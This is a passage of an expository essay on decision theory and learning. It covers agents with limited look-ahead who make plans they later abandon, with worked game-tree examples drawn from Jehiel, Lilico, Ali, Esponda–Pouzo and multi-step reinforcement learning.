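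second judgment, because it chooses its first move by working out what to do given how it will act afterwards.

The main complaint about actualism is that it lets people off too easily, since they can escape a duty just by being disposed to neglect it. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one today. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) takes the middle position that imperfect people need to predict their own failures to manage themselves, but must not use those predictions as excuses. On this view, what they would ideally do keeps some independent weight even when they know they won't do it.

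This complaint assumes that the later choice is a fault the person could correct. That is true of the agent that leaves every other payoff, but not of the agent in Lilico's tree, which is right to refuse the second Up. Actualists and possibilists would agree about both trees if they considered all the payoffs. Both would recommend Down in Lilico's tree, where the best possible result of Up and its actual result are both 0, and Up in Jehiel's, where both results are 2. They disagree only about what the agent should do given what it can see.

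Jackson and Pargetter's own view allows both answers. Procrastinate ought to decline if his options are accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write the review if his options are whole courses of action. Similarly, the self-forecaster chooses among first moves and the planner among plans. But Procrastinate still has to answer the invitation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this view doesn't determine which "ought" should guide him.

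Smith's two definitions of ability bear more directly on Rubinstein's second premise. On her first definition, an agent can carry out a series of acts if it can perform the first and, after each one, will be able to perform the next. The agent in Lilico's tree can go Up, Up in this sense. On her second definition, an agent can do something later only if wanting to do it now would lead it to do it then. At the start, the agent wants to go Up twice but won't, so it cannot go Up, Up in this sense.

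Rubinstein's second premise is therefore true of Lilico's tree on the first definition and false on the second. But on the first definition, his third premise is much weaker, since a course that the agent could take but won't doesn't help it choose a first move. With growing payoffs, the answer depends on whether wanting to take both payoffs would change what the agent expects of itself. If it would, the agent can take both, even on the second definition.

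Later philosophers, called securitists, proposed a compromise based on the second definition. They hold that an agent should treat its later conduct as given only where it can't control that conduct now. Procrastinate should therefore accept if resolving now to write the review would get it written, and otherwise decline. Lilico's refinement makes the same distinction, although he was trying to select among equilibria, not to say what anyone ought to do.

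### Predicting a choice and making it

Several philosophers hold that an agent can't sensibly predict a choice while deciding how to make it, a separate argument that might seem to rule out the self-forecaster altogether. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) argues for this using bets, and an example from Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) can illustrate the argument. Suppose you are about to choose between red and white wine, you prefer red, and someone offers you a bet that pays 10 if you choose red. You can guarantee a win by choosing the wine you already want, so you should be willing to pay any price up to 10 for the bet. If the highest price you would pay measures how likely you think the outcome is, you must be certain that you will choose red. But then white is no longer a real possibility, and you have nothing to decide.

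Levi concludes that people should assign no probabilities to the options they are choosing among, at least if those probabilities are meant to guide their bets. He doesn't claim that having them is incoherent. Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that such probabilities serve no purpose, since a person choosing between options compares what each would bring, not how likely they are to choose it.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz disputes both arguments. Against the betting argument, he objects that someone ready to take the bet and choose red together may not be ready to take the bet on its own. Someone with any doubt about choosing red would hesitate to pay 10 for a bet that can return no more than 10. Levi answers that the person controls both the bet and the choice, which leaves no room for such doubt. Hájek rejects the whole thesis and suggests several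 uses for these probabilities. James Joyce also allows them, but he is closer to Levi than he first appears, because he thinks a deliberating person may set aside evidence about which option they are likely to choose.

The self-forecaster doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it predicts only its later choices. Levi accepts predictions about choices that the agent is not currently deliberating about or doesn't control. He also uses his thesis to deny that a strategy for a whole sequence of choices is an option at the start. In Lilico's tree, the agent's options at the first choice are therefore Up and Down, not the sequences "Up, Up" and "Up, Down". Levi's thesis thus counts against the look-ahead planner, which treats its later moves as if it could choose them now.

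Levi's thesis matters when the self-forecaster reaches the second choice, because it must then stop treating Down as a prediction and decide what to do. This causes no trouble in Lilico's tree, where the agent can now see the forced loss and so has a reason to go Down that doesn't depend on the forecast. But with growing payoffs, an agent that reconsidered its choice in each period might notice that nothing prevents it from taking every payoff.

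An agent can learn what it will do by deciding, which rests on reasons for acting, or by predicting, which rests on evidence. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference with a volunteer whose thoughts and behaviour neuroscientists control through a chip in the brain. They announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, and the volunteer believes them and so can predict the walk without having decided to take it. At the start of Lilico's tree, the agent's reasons conflict with its evidence, because the payoffs it can see are reasons to plan a second Up, but its experience is evidence that it will go Down.

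The self-forecaster trusts evidence that it can't explain. In *Backward induction and beliefs about oneself*, Bacharach (1992) argues that even in one-person problems, working backwards from the end can require deeper beliefs than people can hold, so the usual solutions can't count as rational in the usual sense. He proposes a standard of rationality modelled on reliabilism, the theory that a belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it. By such a standard, the self-forecaster could rationally rely on its forecast of Down if it had a reliable way of forming such beliefs.

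### Keeping the plan

Both the planner and the self-forecaster do whatever looks best at each date. Edward McClennen argued instead in 1990 for resolute choice, in which an agent settles on a plan and keeps to it even when another course looks better. Rabinowicz reports that McClennen thought this better than the sophisticated policy of predicting one's later choices and planning around them. But McClennen conceded that only short-sighted agents, not sophisticated ones, fall into money pumps, which are series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the agent worse off.

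The plan-keeper is a resolute agent with limited look-ahead. In both decision problems, once it has gone Up, it earns less by keeping its plan than by switching, because when it looks ahead again it sees a payoff that it could not see when it made the plan. Rubinstein's two players, who take turns giving, would also lose by being resolute. Each keeps planning to refuse, and carrying out that plan would end the giving permanently.

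In 1994, David Gauthier defended a milder policy, under which an agent keeps a plan only while it can expect to do better by continuing than if it had never adopted the plan. This policy would release the agent in Lilico's tree, where continuing brings −1 and opening with Down would have brought 1. In Jehiel's tree, continuing brings 3/2 and Down would have brought 1, so the agent would keep to its plan and pass up the 2 it could get by abandoning it.

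Resoluteness works better in the conflicts that Strotz studied, where the earlier and later selves see the same payoffs but weigh them differently. In Lattimore and Hutter's problem with shifting weights, the later self has learned nothing that the earlier one would want to know, so an agent that judges by its original weights gains by sticking to its plan. This doesn't explain why the original weights should count for more than the later ones.

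Resoluteness can also help an agent with a short view if it looked further ahead when it made its plan. In the variation on Lilico's tree in which a forced gain of 5 follows the loss of 3, an agent with time to think at the outset looks ahead with k = 3, sees that Up, Up is worth 4 in all, and chooses Up. By the second choice it is in a hurry and has only k = 1, so it sees the loss but not the gain, and Down looks better. It gets 4 if it keeps to the plan and 0 if it switches. The same reasoning supports following a rule learned from someone with a longer view. An agent whose look-ahead length stays the same can't defend resoluteness this way so easily. Its second look always reaches one period further than its first, which can mislead it, but it can't tell from what it sees when this is happening.

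Resolve is easiest when payoffs grow. An agent that resolves to take every payoff, and trusts itself to do so, never later prefers to do something else. Unlike McClennen's resolute agent, it never has to act against its judgement.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, defends plans but does not require agents to keep all of them. Roy (2005) summarises his account in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* An intention is a fairly stable state that leads the agent to act on it and, until the agent reconsiders, to ignore options that conflict with it. Plans consist of intentions, usually general ones whose details the agent fills in later. Roy argues that an ideal agent does not need such plans, because it can work out a complete strategy without effort. For an agent with limited powers, plans reduce the number of options to consider. Lilico, who counts machine states, also treats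 planning as a way to save effort.

Bratman also requires plans to be consistent with the agent's beliefs, meaning that the agent could carry them out if those beliefs were true. A self-forecaster that believes it will go Down at the second choice can't consistently plan Up, Up. This supports Lilico's idea of ignoring plans that one knows one would abandon. It also explains why the self-forecaster can't become resolute just by adopting the plan, since it would first need grounds to believe it would carry out the plan. The look-ahead planner doesn't believe it will go Down, so it can form that plan consistently.

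An agent that planned in Bratman's way could go Up, leave its second move open, and look again. It would then earn the same as the look-ahead planner in both trees, without breaking a plan. But it would still need an estimate of what the next position is worth to decide whether to go Up.

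## The argument that experience would expose the unfulfilled plan

An agent that repeatedly faces Lilico's tree and plans Up, Up each time will go Down at the second choice every time. It should eventually notice, according to an argument Jehiel made in 1998 about players who correctly predict their opponent but plan their own moves. He thought that in the long run they would realise that they don't do what they planned. In 2003 he applied the argument to his own one-person problem. After many repetitions, the agent is unlikely to go on believing that it can stick to its plan, so its behaviour is unlikely to last. Strotz had expected something similar of people whose weights shift. Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, quotes his remark that someone who keeps breaking plans "may learn to distrust his future behavior, and may do something about it".

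Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent meets the same situation repeatedly.
2. It observes what it does at the later choice.
3. It revises its belief about its own later behaviour to fit what it has observed.
4. Its first move depends on that belief.

If all four hold, the look-ahead planner's behaviour will not last. In Lilico's tree, correcting the agent's belief lowers the value of opening with Up from 2 to 0, so the agent instead stops immediately and takes 1. Jehiel concluded that a player can avoid time inconsistency only if it chooses just its present action, as the self-forecaster does.

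### A model of learning to forecast

Jehiel's 1998 paper also formally models how players come to forecast correctly. Two players take turns forever, and each starts with a finite collection of forecasting rules. Each rule gives a forecast for every turn and every action the player might take. The collection includes every rule that repeats in a cycle up to a certain length, which guarantees that it contains the rules belonging to limited foresight equilibria.

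The player ranks its rules by plausibility on a scale with a fixed number of levels. Only one rule at a time occupies level 1, the most plausible, and the player chooses the action that looks best according to that rule. Occasionally the player makes a mistake and may take any action.

After enough further moves, the player checks what each rule predicted for the action the player took. If the leading rule was right, each rule that was wrong drops one level towards the bottom of the scale. If the leading rule was wrong, each rival that was right moves one level closer to it. If a rival reaches the leading rule's level, the player's whole ranking may change at random, and any rule may take the lead.

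Jehiel proves two propositions about this process. According to Proposition 1, if players never make mistakes, play settles into a pattern in which each player's leading rule correctly predicts everything that happens. Such a pattern is a self-confirming equilibrium, so the rule may still be wrong about situations that never arise. According to Proposition 2, rare mistakes remove the patterns that depend on these untested errors. As the probability of a mistake approaches zero, so does the share of time that play spends in them, and only limited foresight equilibria remain.

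His example shows how this happens. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and both have k = 1. Jehiel states only which payoffs must be larger than which. The following numbers, invented here, meet his conditions. Player 2 earns 1 in each period when its action is L and 0 when it is R. Player 1 earns 2 in each period when its own action is U. When its action is D, it earns 3 against L and 0 against R. Each player has two rules:

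| Rule | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Player 1, suspicious | L follows U, R follows D |
| Player 1, trusting | L follows U, L follows D |
| Player 2, expecting U | U follows L, U follows R |
| Player 2, expecting D | D follows L, U follows R |

The scale has three levels. At the start, the suspicious rule and the rule expecting U are at level 1, and the other two are at level 3. When player 1 faces L, it values U at 2 + 2 = 4 over two periods and D at 3 + 0 = 3, so it plays U. Player 2 plays L. They can repeat these moves indefinitely, because player 1's two rules make the same prediction after U. But player 2 would also play L after D, so player 1 earns 1 less in every period than it would by playing D.

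Suppose player 1 plays D by mistake. Player 2 answers with L, and the trusting rule rises to level 2. Player 1 goes back to U, which gives it no new evidence about the two rules, so the trusting rule stays at level 2. A second mistaken D, again followed by L, puts the two rules at the same level. Player 1 may now adopt the trusting rule, value D at 3 + 3 = 6, and play D at every turn. Player 2's forecasts of U then start to fail, and it comes to expect D. The players have reached the equilibrium in which player 1 always plays D and player 2 always plays L.

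This equilibrium is much harder to leave. A single mistaken U raises player 2's old rule by one level, but player 1's next D lowers it again. Only two mistakes on consecutive turns can bring player 2's rules to the same level. If player 1 makes a given mistake once in a hundred turns on average, making it twice takes about 200 turns, but making it twice in a row takes about 10,100. This difference grows as mistakes become rarer, which is why Proposition 2 holds in the limit.

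The result depends on how players remember and revise. Jehiel calls the random change of ranking probably the least satisfactory feature of the model, and leaves open whether Proposition 2 holds without it. He also notes that if players remembered only a limited number of past moves, the result would hold only if that number grew without limit as mistakes became rarer. Otherwise players could forget one revealing mistake before they made the next.

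### From planning to forecasting

Jehiel's claim that a planner would turn into a self-forecaster rests on an informal argument, not on the model. The model's players forecast their own later moves from the start, just as they forecast the opponent's. In the example where each player has two rules, the look-ahead is too short for players to forecast their own moves. The model comes closest to time inconsistency when it allows rules that contradict themselves, for instance by predicting one move for a certain date and then, at the player's next turn, a different move for the same date. Jehiel points out that such rules lose plausibility because they fit the observations less well. But a look-ahead planner has no forecasting rule for its own moves that could lose plausibility in this way.

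We can still apply his way of updating to an agent that meets Lilico's tree repeatedly. Suppose the agent has two candidate beliefs about itself, "after Up, I go Up" at level 1 and "after Up, I go Down" at level 3. It opens with Up, as the planner does, and then goes Down, which moves the second belief to level 2. After another round both beliefs are at level 1, and from then on the agent may adopt the second one and open with Down. The agent can discover that the first belief is false without making any mistakes, because acting on that belief leads it to the position where the belief fails.

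The same reasoning covers many one-person problems. For each opening move a, let V(a) be the visible payoff of the best plan that begins with a, and let F(a) be the visible payoff given what the agent will actually do after a. The best plan looks at least as good as the agent's actual course, so V(a) is never less than F(a). Suppose the agent starts with the estimates V(a) and replaces V(a) with F(a) whenever it tries a. It will keep trying openings until it finds one whose corrected value is at least as high as all its other estimates. Since those estimates are never too low, that opening has the highest F(a), so it is the one the self-forecaster would choose.

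This argument supports the informal step only if the agent's later behaviour stays the same while it learns about its opening. In a longer problem, the agent might try an opening before it has finished learning about its later choices, do badly, and never try that opening again.

This kind of learning also doesn't always raise the agent's payoff. In Jehiel's problem, it would turn a planner with a payoff of 2 into a self-forecaster with a payoff of 1. An agent that recorded its payoffs instead of its moves would have no reason to make this change.

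Too much self-distrust is harder to correct. In the version of Lilico's tree with a forced loss of 1, an agent that wrongly expects to go Down never discovers its error. An agent could come to hold this false expectation by learning correctly. Suppose it learns to stop while the loss is 3, and the loss later falls to 1. Its forecast that it would go Down is now false, but it will find out only if it goes Up by mistake or as an experiment.

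### Situations that do not return

People make many important choices only once. Someone who chooses a first career or a retirement date may later discover that the plan was bad, but can't make the choice again.

Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, doubts that experience corrects every mistake, even in familiar kinds of situations. In a complex environment, people have expectations about so many situations that they are unlikely to collect enough evidence on each. Strictly speaking, nobody meets the same economic environment twice, so people must pool evidence from different situations. His analogy-based expectation equilibrium describes players who know only the average behaviour in each group of situations and expect that average in every situation in the group.

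An agent that pools evidence about its own choices across cases may keep making the same moves as the planner. Suppose it can't tell Lilico's original tree from the version with a forced loss of 1, and the milder version makes up 60 percent of the cases it meets. If it always opens with Up, it will go Up again in the milder version and Down in the original. It correctly learns from its record that it goes Up again 60 percent of the time, so it values opening with Up at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, more than the 1 for stopping. It therefore opens with Up every time, turns back in 40 percent of cases, and earns 0.6 on average. More experience of the same kind won't change this. Strictly, the agent no longer has an unfulfilled plan, because it expects to turn back 40 percent of the time, but it still moves as the planner does.

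Players in Jehiel's survey don't form such beliefs about themselves because, he explains, a player remembers its strategy and so doesn't need a theory about its own behaviour. This works in his setting because a plan that is best at the start is also best at each later move. A footnote mentions an alternative that treats the same player at different positions as several players, who may hold beliefs about one another. A short-sighted agent needs something like this alternative, because its plan doesn't reliably predict what it will do.

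People can make up for missing experience by learning from others. The survey allows for third parties who give newcomers statistics about past behaviour, so someone making a retirement plan for the first time could look up how often other people kept theirs. But they would have to accept that the figures apply to them. Self-knowledge in one area may not help much in another. Ali remarks that a person might understand their own tendency to procrastinate and still misjudge how addicted they could become to a drug.

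Some recent economic models include time inconsistency without trying to explain how it survives learning. *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes agents who look ahead a limited distance and rely on approximate values beyond it. Their forecast errors are part of the equilibrium, and the paper presents time inconsistency as an advantage because it brings the model closer to behavioural research. The model includes shocks to the whole economy, so people seldom face the same conditions twice, which makes Jehiel's assumption of a recurring situation less convincing there. But a model that assumes persistent errors can't be used to test whether real agents would correct them.

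### Blaming circumstances

A planner that does observe its own behaviour might treat each broken plan as an exception, caused perhaps by tiredness or an unusual event. Jehiel's learners can make similar excuses because they can't tell which past moves, including their own, were mistakes. But a planner that needs an excuse every time will gradually shift towards a belief that explains its behaviour without one.

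Suppose an agent facing Lilico's tree considers two possibilities. Either it carries out its plan 90 percent of the time, or it does so only 10 percent of the time. At the start it gives the first possibility a probability of 99 percent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, each broken plan divides the odds in favour of the first possibility by 9:

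| Broken plans so far | Odds that it usually keeps its plan | Value of opening with Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.22 to 1 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.14 to 1 | 0.39 |

After the third broken plan, the agent values Up at less than the 1 it would get for stopping, so it changes its first move. Even strong initial confidence delays this change only briefly. Ali reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. People who can't tell how much circumstances contributed to their lapses will probably learn more slowly, but they still eventually learn enough under conditions described below.

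An agent can explain away its unfulfilled plans forever if the truth is not among the beliefs it can hold. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) study such agents in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. Each player has a set of models of the world and may be unable to consider any others. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the player's strategy is best given its belief, and the belief gives weight only to the models in its set that fit best, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. A player's actions determine which data it sees, so they also affect which model fits best.

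One example is an instructor who praises or criticises students and then sees them perform again. Each performance is actually an independent random draw, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one and a good one by a worse one, whatever the instructor says. The instructor can't consider this possibility and assumes that the next performance will equal the last one plus the effect of the feedback. Because criticism mostly follows bad performances and praise mostly follows good ones, criticism seems to help and praise seems to do harm. The instructor therefore becomes too critical, and every new class appears to confirm the belief that criticism works better.

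A planner could make a comparable error about itself. Suppose it believes that it carries out its plans unless an accident prevents it, and it can only consider accident rates up to 40 percent. In Lilico's tree it breaks its plan every time, so the highest rate it can consider fits its experience best. It settles on 40 percent and values opening with Up at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so it goes Up forever. If it could consider rates above 50 percent, it would eventually stop.

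Occasional mistakes would not help this agent, because it already reaches the second choice every time and sees what it does there. In Jehiel's model, mistakes correct beliefs that nobody has tested, and this works because the true forecasting rules are among those the players consider. Esponda and Pouzo show that when the possibilities a player considers include the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, so any remaining false beliefs concern actions the player doesn't take.

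One can reply that an agent this rigid is unrealistic. If accidents happened at most 40 percent of the time, the chance of 20 in a row would be at most about 1 in 90 million. A reasonable person would doubt the model long before the twentieth accident, but the learners in this theory never check whether their best model is a good one. The instructor's mistake is more realistic, because the data always contain the improvement the instructor expects from criticism.

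The look-ahead planner as usually defined is even more rigid, because it is certain that it will follow its plan. If it departs from the plan, it cannot update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is undefined after an event to which every available model assigned a probability of zero. Esponda and Pouzo exclude such agents by assumption. Jehiel's plausibility levels can handle this case, since a failed prediction lowers a rule's plausibility instead of eliminating the rule.

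### When distrust stops the learning

Ali's article examines how people learn about the strength of their own temptations. He divides a person into a Planner, who looks ahead and has consistent preferences, and a Doer, who makes the daily choices and gives in to temptation. The Planner knows which way the Doer will be tempted but not how strongly.

In his simplest example, an activity such as exercise brings a benefit b each day, and its cost varies uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Before learning the day's cost, the Planner either commits to exercising or leaves the decision to the Doer, who exercises only if the cost is below θb, where θ measures self-control. When θ = 1, the Doer exercises exactly when the benefit exceeds the cost, as the Planner wants. Commitment prevents the Doer from being lazy, but it also forces the person to exercise on days when the cost exceeds the benefit.

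Some numbers, chosen here to fit Ali's conditions, make the problem concrete. Let b = 3/4, and suppose the Doer is either strong, with θ = 1, or weak, with θ = 1/3:

| Doer | Share of days with exercise if free to choose | Average payoff if free to choose | Average payoff under commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3/4 | 9/32 | 8/32 |
| Weak | 1/4 | 5/32 | 8/32 |

A Planner that considers only the next day leaves the Doer free as long as it thinks the probability that the Doer is strong is at least 3/4, or odds of 3 to 1. Suppose it starts with odds of 9 to 1. Each day with exercise multiplies the odds by 3, and each day without it divides them by 3. The Planner therefore commits as soon as days without exercise outnumber days with exercise by two.

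If the Doer is weak, the Planner is certain to end up committing every day, which is the right choice. If the Doer is strong, an early run of costly days can still lead the Planner to do this, with a probability of 1/9. It then never learns that it could have trusted the Doer, because both types do the same thing under commitment. A Planner that values information will experiment for longer, but Ali proves that it may still stop experimenting with a strong Doer unless it is perfectly patient.

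Overconfidence therefore disappears in the long run, but excessive distrust may not. The same is true of the agent in Lilico's tree. If it trusts its plan too much, it reaches the second choice and sees what it does there, but if it trusts itself too little, it avoids that choice and doesn't find out what it would have done.

With a partial commitment, the Planner can keep learning about the Doer. In Ali's example, the Planner can pay a deposit and get a reward if the Doer exercises. With the numbers above, the best contract for a weak Doer has a deposit of 3/8 and a reward of 1/2. The weak Doer then exercises whenever the cost is below 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, as the Planner wants, and on average earns back the whole deposit. A strong Doer would exercise every day under this contract, so a single day off reveals that the Doer is weak, and a long run without one means that it is probably strong.

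Ali generalises this into a condition on the available commitments. For some types of Doer, the Planner's best choice may be to remove all freedom. The condition requires that, for any type that should keep some freedom and almost any type that should have none, some available commitment would leave the first type some freedom and the second none. The Planner can then learn from the Doer's behaviour without any immediate loss. If the condition holds, the Planner eventually does as well as if it had always known the Doer's type, however patient it is and whatever its initial beliefs, provided they rule out no type. If the condition fails, there are some initial beliefs from which the Planner may never do that well.

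Saving meets the condition because people who put money into assets that are hard to sell guarantee themselves a minimum level of saving but remain free to save more, so they keep learning from how much they spend. Ali concludes that savers who start out unsure of their self-control eventually choose their commitments as if they understood it fully. This provides part of the justification for assuming that savers are sophisticated, which Tyson found missing from applied economics. It doesn't show how long learning takes. Ali expects people to start out too optimistic, and to learn more slowly when they also have to find out what their actions are worth. A patient person may also tolerate many lapses to learn from them, and so can be hard to tell from a naive person for a while.

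These results strengthen Jehiel's case against the naive agent in Strotz's theory. Ali points out that a partly naive person may, in every period, see behaviour that contradicts their beliefs. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that the person doesn't revise those beliefs, which amounts to assuming that the person gets no feedback about payoffs or past behaviour.

The results apply less directly to an agent with limited look-ahead. Ali's Planner knows that any departure from its wishes is due to temptation, so it is right to consider commitment. The agent in Lilico's tree turns back for a good reason. If it mistook this for giving in to temptation and bound itself to go Up twice, it could no longer observe what it would have chosen. But it would lose 3 every time, and might learn something else from that.

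### When a corrected belief changes nothing

An agent that learns to predict its own behavior perfectly may still make the same first move. In the saving example with logarithmic utility, a planner could correct its belief about next period's consumption without changing what it consumes in any period.

A small change to Lilico's tree has a similar effect. Suppose stopping at once brings −1/2 instead of 1. The planner still opens with Up and then goes Down, for a total of 0. Once it has learned to expect this, it values opening with Up at 0 instead of 2, but 0 is still better than −1/2, so it makes the same two moves without a false plan. In general, if the values of the other openings are already correct, learning changes the first move only when the planner overestimates its favourite opening by more than that opening's initial lead over the next best. The overestimate is 2 in both trees,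 but the lead is 1 in the original and 5/2 in the altered one.

In such cases Jehiel's argument still implies that the agent will lose the false belief, but the agent's moves will stay the same. Seeing someone repeatedly set out on a course and turn back is therefore not enough to show that they have failed to learn.

An agent might also conclude from its broken plans that it should look further ahead. In his 1998 paper, Jehiel suggests that a player who understands the next k moves well might extend its view to k + 1. He conjectures that if some strategies remain in equilibrium for all sufficiently long look-ahead lengths, play would end up at those strategies. He did not analyse the process, and he notes that a confident player might shorten its view instead. The smokers that Jehiel and Lilico describe change by looking further ahead, not by discovering an error about themselves.

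In both trees, a look-ahead of k = 2 amounts to full foresight. So in Lilico's tree, looking further ahead does as well as better forecasting one's own later choices, and in Jehiel's tree it does better.

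## Learning what positions are worth instead of what one will do

Jehiel's argument concerns an agent that tracks its own moves, but a look-ahead planner that tracks its payoffs instead may learn something different. In Jehiel's problem, it records a payoff of 2 for opening with Up and 1 for stopping, so it keeps opening with Up, whereas an agent that accurately forecasts its own moves would stop. In Lilico's problem, the planner records 0 for Up and 1 for Down, so it learns to stop, as the accurate forecaster does.

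Recording payoffs therefore leads the agent to the right opening move in both trees, but in Jehiel's it doesn't correct the false plan. The agent can go on intending a second Up forever. Comparing planned and actual totals wouldn't reveal the error either, because the agent plans to earn 0 + 2 and does earn 2, though one period later than planned and by a different route.

### Learning from payoffs without a plan

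An agent can learn a good deal from payoffs without looking ahead. *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation* (Jehiel and Samet, 2000) describes a player who assigns a number, called a valuation, to each of its moves. The player chooses the available move with the highest valuation, and after each round it revises the valuations of the moves it made. It needs to know only which moves are available on its turn.

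The outcome depends on how the player revises its valuations. In one of Jehiel and Samet's examples, a single player chooses between R, which pays 2, and L, which leads to a choice between 10 and −10. Suppose the player replaces a move's valuation with the latest payoff it brought. If its first try at L ends in −10, it chooses R from then on. Occasional random moves take it back to L, but they also sometimes make it pick the −10 by mistake. Each time that happens, L's valuation drops to −10, and the player stays with R until another random move. They calculate that the player ends up with 10 only half the time.

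The player can avoid this problem by valuing each move at its average payoff over all the rounds in which it made that move. If it picks the −10 in one try out of ten, L is worth 8 and stays well ahead of R. Jehiel and Samet prove that in any finite game where backward induction gives a single answer, if every player averages this way and explores rarely enough, play eventually matches that answer except for the exploratory moves. A lone agent with no look-ahead would therefore learn to go Up, Down, Up in Jehiel's tree and to stop at once in Lilico's.

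To learn what positions are worth, the agent has to visit every position many times. Jehiel and Samet point out that almost every chess position after the first few moves has occurred only once in recorded history.

### Why correct frontier values remove the problem

An agent with limited look-ahead can use learned values for the positions at its frontier, where the look-ahead stops. If those values are correct, looking only a short way ahead does not make its plans worse. Suppose a single agent faces a finite tree without ties, meaning that at every choice one action can lead to a better total than any other. The agent plans k steps ahead and values each frontier position at what it will get from there, given how it will actually behave. Then every plan it makes is optimal, and it carries out each one without changing it.

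This needs a proof, because the assumption does not imply that the agent will behave well at positions beyond its frontier. Let V(x) be the best total available from position x, and G(x) the total this agent will get from x.

1. Where no moves remain, V and G are both 0.
2. Now take a position x, and suppose that G = V at every position with fewer moves left, counting along the longest route to the end. Every frontier position that the agent sees from x has fewer moves left than x, so its value is correct in the stronger sense that it equals V.
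3. The agent's plan at x therefore maximises the visible payoffs plus V at the frontier. That maximum is V(x), so the plan is the start of the best course from x.
4. The agent's first move pays u and leads to some position y. From y it gets G(y) = V(y), so G(x) = u + V(y) = V(x).

Repeating steps 2 to 4 back to the start gives G = V everywhere. If there are no ties, each position has only one best course, and the best course from y is the rest of the best course from x. The agent's new plan at y therefore matches its old plan as far as the old plan went.

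With k = 1, the correct frontier values in Jehiel's problem are −1/2 after Up, Up and 2 after Up, Down. In Lilico's problem, the correct value after Up, Up is −3. With these values, the agent calculates the true total for every plan, so it plans Up, Down in Jehiel's problem and follows that plan, and it stops at once in Lilico's. A self-forecaster with the same frontier values would also choose correctly, because it would value each opening at u + V(y). In these trees, the two agents disagree only when their frontier values are wrong.

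Correctly forecasting one's own moves does not provide the same guarantee. In Jehiel's problem, the self-forecaster that stops for 1 correctly predicts what it would do next, but its forecast covers only the next k periods. A correct frontier value accounts for everything until the end.

The values must also be correct at positions the agent doesn't visit. Suppose that in Jehiel's problem the agent starts with a value of 1/2 for both frontier positions and learns only from the payoffs it collects. It plans Up, Up, switches to Down at the second choice, and learns that the position after Up, Down is worth 2. The plan Up, Up still looks better, at 2 + 1/2, and the agent never reaches the position that would correct this value. If it chose Up at the second choice by mistake even once, it would discover the −1/2 and stop planning Up, Up.

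### Look-ahead in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards, has studied this combination of look-ahead and learned values. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines an h-greedy policy, which at every position takes the first action of the plan that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + γ^h v(s_h).

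Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the payoffs at successive steps, γ is a discount factor, and v(s_h) is the value of the position at the frontier. A program that follows this policy is a look-ahead planner with h = k + 1.

The paper's algorithm alternates between finding the h-greedy policy for the current values and estimating what that policy earns from each position. These estimates become the new values. They are based on replanning at every move, so they already reflect the effect of any plans the program drops. According to *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024), no round of this procedure makes the policy worse.

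The procedure works in a finite tree without ties because each round extends the region where the agent chooses correctly by k + 1 moves. After the first round, the agent chooses correctly wherever it can see to the end. Once it has valued those positions correctly, it also chooses correctly wherever its frontier falls among them. A tree with twelve moves takes at most twelve rounds when k = 0 and at most four when k = 2.

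*Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) reports a similar reduction for infinite-horizon problems with discounting, where looking h steps ahead divides the bound on the number of rounds by h. Each round requires more computation, which grows exponentially with h in the worst case.

An agent that adopts the new policy only part of the time may do worse than before. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, found that mixing a new multi-step policy with the old one is guaranteed to improve performance only if the new policy gets enough weight, even when every value is exact. With one-step look-ahead, any weight is enough.

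Lilico's tree without the loss of 3 gives a simple case. Suppose the agent's old policy is to go Down at both choices, which earns 1. With k = 1 it sees that Up, Up is worth 2, so the new policy is to go Up at both. If at each choice it follows the new policy with probability p and the old one otherwise, its average payoff is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 2p = 1 − p + 2p².

This is less than 1 when p is between 0 and 1/2, because the agent too often goes Up and then fails to follow through. With k = 0, the agent would rely on the old policy's value of 0 for the second choice, so it would still open with Down and change only its second move, which can't reduce its payoff.

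### One value for several positions

So far each position has had its own value, which is impossible in chess. Jehiel points out that a program that scores positions by a few features gives the same score to positions that share those features, so it pools them whether or not its designer thinks of it that way. Pooling lets the program learn from far fewer games, but it can again lead the program to make plans it doesn't carry out.

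This invented example uses Jehiel's tree. The agent has k = 1 and gives the positions after Up, Up and after Up, Down the same value w, which starts at 0. It values the plan Up, Up at 2 + w and the plan Up, Down at 0 + w. The first plan is better whatever w is, so the agent opens with Up and intends to go Up again. At the second choice it can see the last payoffs, so it goes Down and collects 2. Because it got this 2 from one of the positions that share w, w becomes 2.

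From then on, the agent expects 2 + 2 = 4 from Up, Up. Each time, it plans this, switches and earns 2. The payoff it records at the frontier is always 2, which matches w. Occasional mistakes no longer help either. If the agent went Up at the second choice one time in ten, w would fall to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1/2 = 1.75, but w counts equally towards both plans, so Up, Up would still be ahead by 2.

The false plan does no harm here, because Up is the right opening anyway. It would do harm if stopping at once gave 3 instead of 1. With w = 0, the agent values Up, Up at 2 and correctly stops. But if it once opens with Up by mistake, it then collects 2, sets w to 2, and now values Up, Up at 4. From then on it opens with Up, so learning has reduced its reward from 3 to 2 each time.

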